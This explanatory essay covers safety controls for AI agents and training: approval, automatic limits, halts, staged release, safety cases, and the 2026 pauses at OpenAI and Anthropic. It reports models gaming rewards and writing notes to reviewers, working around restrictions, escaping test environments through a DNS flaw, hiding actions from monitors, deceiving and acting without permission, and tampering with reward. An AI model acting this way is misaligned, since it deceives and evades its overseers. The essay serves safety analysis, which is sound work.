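When an AI agent waits for approval before it acts, the person approving is under much less time pressure, but the decision is no easier to understand. The Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin also waited, and the person it consulted gave the wrong answer. Someone who approves an agent's command has to know what the command will do, and people often use agents for work they could not do themselves.

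The number of requests is another difficulty. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The reviewer then receives 99 real warnings and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alert in 100 is real. After a long run of false alarms, the reviewer can reasonably expect the next to be false too, and may stop looking closely.

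Anthropic had a version of this problem in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Its automated monitors flagged some of the simulated training environments because a model could cheat in them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

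OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are still unsure would therefore stop the run, whereas Knight Capital's staff left the router trading when they were unsure. But the two steps can take an hour in total, which is longer than Knight Capital's fault lasted.

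OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement for customers. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If the customer's own software is running the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so some users will probably learn to approve actions without reviewing them.

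Approval works best for a few important actions whose result a person can judge, such as deleting a named folder or sending a message to a named list. It works badly when every step needs it, partly because a series of steps can be harmful even when each one looks acceptable, as OpenAI's long-running agent showed.

### Automatic limits and halts

Trading is well suited to automatic limits because a broker's computers can count orders and dollars before a trade happens. Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At that rate, if its $2 million limit had been connected and had halted trading, the firm would have lost roughly $140,000 instead of more than $460 million. This estimate is crude, but the gap is so wide that the details hardly matter. The limit would have worked even if nobody knew the old code existed.

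An agent could have similar limits:

| Trading control | What it measures | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position limit | Value of shares held | Money spent, records changed or files deleted |
| Order-rate limit | Orders sent per second | Messages or requests sent to outside systems per minute |
| Duplicate check | The same order sent again | Further attempts at an action that a control has refused |
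| Market hours | When the system may trade | How long the agent may run before someone reviews it |

A limit on refused attempts might have stopped OpenAI's long-running agent, which spent about an hour working around a restriction. Such a limit is much less useful where a single action can do the harm, as one public submission did in that case and one malicious package did in Anthropic's. Trading also has a common unit, money, for adding up very different orders, but no such unit covers a deleted file, a leaked password and a rude e-mail.

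Developers therefore also need outright prohibitions and some way to judge what an action means. Anthropic now runs a classifier, a program that labels the model's actions acceptable or suspect, during its own evaluations. If a model aggressively tries to probe or escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This follows the SEC's principle that controls should act before an order reaches the market. But judging an action is harder than counting, so a classifier can make mistakes that a counter would not.

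Automatic halts can also cause harm. One shut down Ariane 5's navigation units, and the filter that cut off Hakuto-R's altitude sensor was in effect another. A broker's trading system can halt safely because it does little damage when it sends no orders. An AI agent can usually halt safely too, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave them incomplete in both places. Designers need to decide in advance what state an agent should leave its work in when it halts.

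OpenAI has built a system that can stop an AI agent without relying on the agent or the project running it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November announcement, the system, called Control Room, can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not have to build their own. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

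All these controls depend on seeing what the agent does. In October 2026 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

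### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits the harm to the people who have the new version when its fault appears. CrowdStrike's faulty rule file crashed every computer that loaded it. If the company had first sent it to 1% of customers and waited, the other 99% would have escaped. The wait has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. A Patriot battery could no longer track a Scud after 20 hours of running, so an overnight trial would have ended too early to reveal the fault.

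OpenAI now also stages a model's progress inside the company, from isolated research to use by employees and then by the public. The model has to pass a safety review before each move. The failures of OpenAI's long-running agent had come to light during use by employees. OpenAI concluded that an evaluation should match the mix and length of tasks in real use, which applies the old idea of testing to the operational profile to agents. It also found that models which did better on tests built from those incidents behaved more safely afterwards.

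A random 1% of users is a poor first group for a release when a single user can harm many people who do not use the product. If one in 100,000 of a model's 100 million users would use it for a serious cyberattack, a release to 1% of them would include about ten potential attackers. OpenAI judged that Astra, its most capable model at the time, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It therefore gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of chosen testers rather than a random sample of users. Hand-picked experts are not typical users, however, so their trial provides less evidence about ordinary use.

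Neither kind of staging helps with harm that happens before release. In the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models reached outside systems during tests, before any customer had a chance to find a fault. For highly capable agents, the test environment needs its own safeguards.

Rollback also has a version peculiar to AI. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and can return to one if the model starts to learn something bad. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. It also had to change the training environments, since repeating the same training from the old checkpoint would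 have repeated the mistake of Knight Capital's rollback.

### Operating limits for a general-purpose model

The makers of driverless cars state an operational design domain, which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the car may drive itself. A regulator can then ask for evidence about only those conditions. This works only if the maker has real evidence from within the domain and the car can detect when it is leaving the domain and respond safely.

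All of these safeguards can fail. Waymo's recalls for flooded lanes and freeway construction zones suggest that a road can stay on the approved map after its conditions become unsafe. In the San Francisco power cut, the cars recognised the dark traffic lights but could not get enough of the help they requested. Anyone defining an operating domain also has to name the conditions that matter, which the Ariane partners failed to do.

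A general-purpose AI model may not be able to have a domain, because people can type anything into it and developers sell it largely for that breadth. A car can measure its speed and look up the road on a map, but no instrument reliably detects that a conversation has moved from homework to a personal crisis. A domain of "everyday questions" would be almost impossible to enforce, and much of the product's value comes from questions nobody expected.

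Limits on what the model can reach are much easier to state. A developer can specify which tools an agent may use, which websites it may contact, how much money it may spend, how long it may run and who may use it, and a computer can check each of these limits. OpenAI's rule that frontier training should have no live internet access is a limit of this kind, and so is its restriction on Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. A developer that has tested an agent on tasks lasting up to eight hours could also say so and stop the agent at eight hours, as the Army should have done with the Patriot at its tested limit.

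Restricting an AI system to a stated operating domain does little to prevent harm from what it says. A chatbot with no tools can still give dangerous advice to someone in distress. Developers can limit the length of a conversation, but they can control its subject only through training and classifiers, which they have also tested on only some conversations. A stated domain therefore suits an agent with defined permissions much better than an open-ended chatbot, even when both run on the same model.

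### Safety cases

A safety case ties the stated limits to the evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An argument that the navigation unit was safe on Ariane 4 would therefore not have shown that it was safe on Ariane 5. Writing out the case would have forced someone to state that the unit was safe for a particular trajectory, and a reviewer could then have asked which trajectory that was.

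OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL training run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

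The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main guidelines, which concern training the model to behave, containing it and monitoring it. Several of them address weaknesses that the 2026 incidents had exposed:

- Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training stops.
- They should use versions of the model from the current training run to attack the environments that contain it.
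- They should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter afterwards.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the proposal also calls for several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each safety case, and for any one of them to be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The managers responsible for training should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

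A single veto is a strong rule on paper, but everyone who holds one works for the company that wants the model, and they may all miss the same gap if they rely on the same summary of the evidence. Ariane's reviewers missed such a gap even though they came from several organisations. The guidelines also cover only RL training, not internal use or public release. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, though it acknowledged that this slowed its releases.

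In December 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each agreed threshold. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities, so perplexity would be a poor limit without other tests. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

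### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

A company can also stop work until it has better evidence. Both companies did so several times during the year:

| When | Company | What it paused or gave up | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three days of completed training on Claude Mythos Preview | Signs that the model was gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments, for about a month | Flawed environments were outpacing its checks |
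| July and August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations, and higher-risk RL environments for several weeks | Models had reached real organisations' systems |
| August | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned RL run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cybersecurity abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet |
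| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on tests of honesty and of staying within its permissions |
| By December | Anthropic | Start of pre-training for new frontier models, delayed by six weeks | Anthropic said the decision was independent of any safety incident |

In August OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to strengthen its monitoring and secure its research environments. Just over three weeks after it restarted its largest run, a research model in training still got limited access to the internet by using a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. OpenAI had hardened the environment against the escapes it knew about and perhaps many others, but nobody had tried this route.

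During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. OpenAI corrected the flaws in its systems before it resumed training with internet access blocked. This is a good test because the agents can find escape routes that their designers did not think of, but a later model may find a route that the present ones cannot. Kim and colleagues found that models share wrong answers. If models also share blind spots, a team of similar agents may miss a route that a different kind of attacker would find.

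Evidence about one version of an AI model may not hold for the next, as GPT-6.1 Astra shows. On 1 September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. It had tested the model with honeypots, tempting targets that a well-behaved model should leave alone, on the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face attack. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Within a month, the intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of deception and was more inclined to push ahead without permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI found the problem through testing and held the model back.

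Anthropic also looked for causes in how it trained its models. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could collect by cheating. To see what such faults can do, it later trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. None of the public models that Anthropic tested in the cybersecurity simulations misbehaved to the same degree.

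Another language model generated the results of every action in those simulations, so they are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur on real systems, but better evidence that flawed training can produce it. Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the July incidents, though it does not think they were the only cause.
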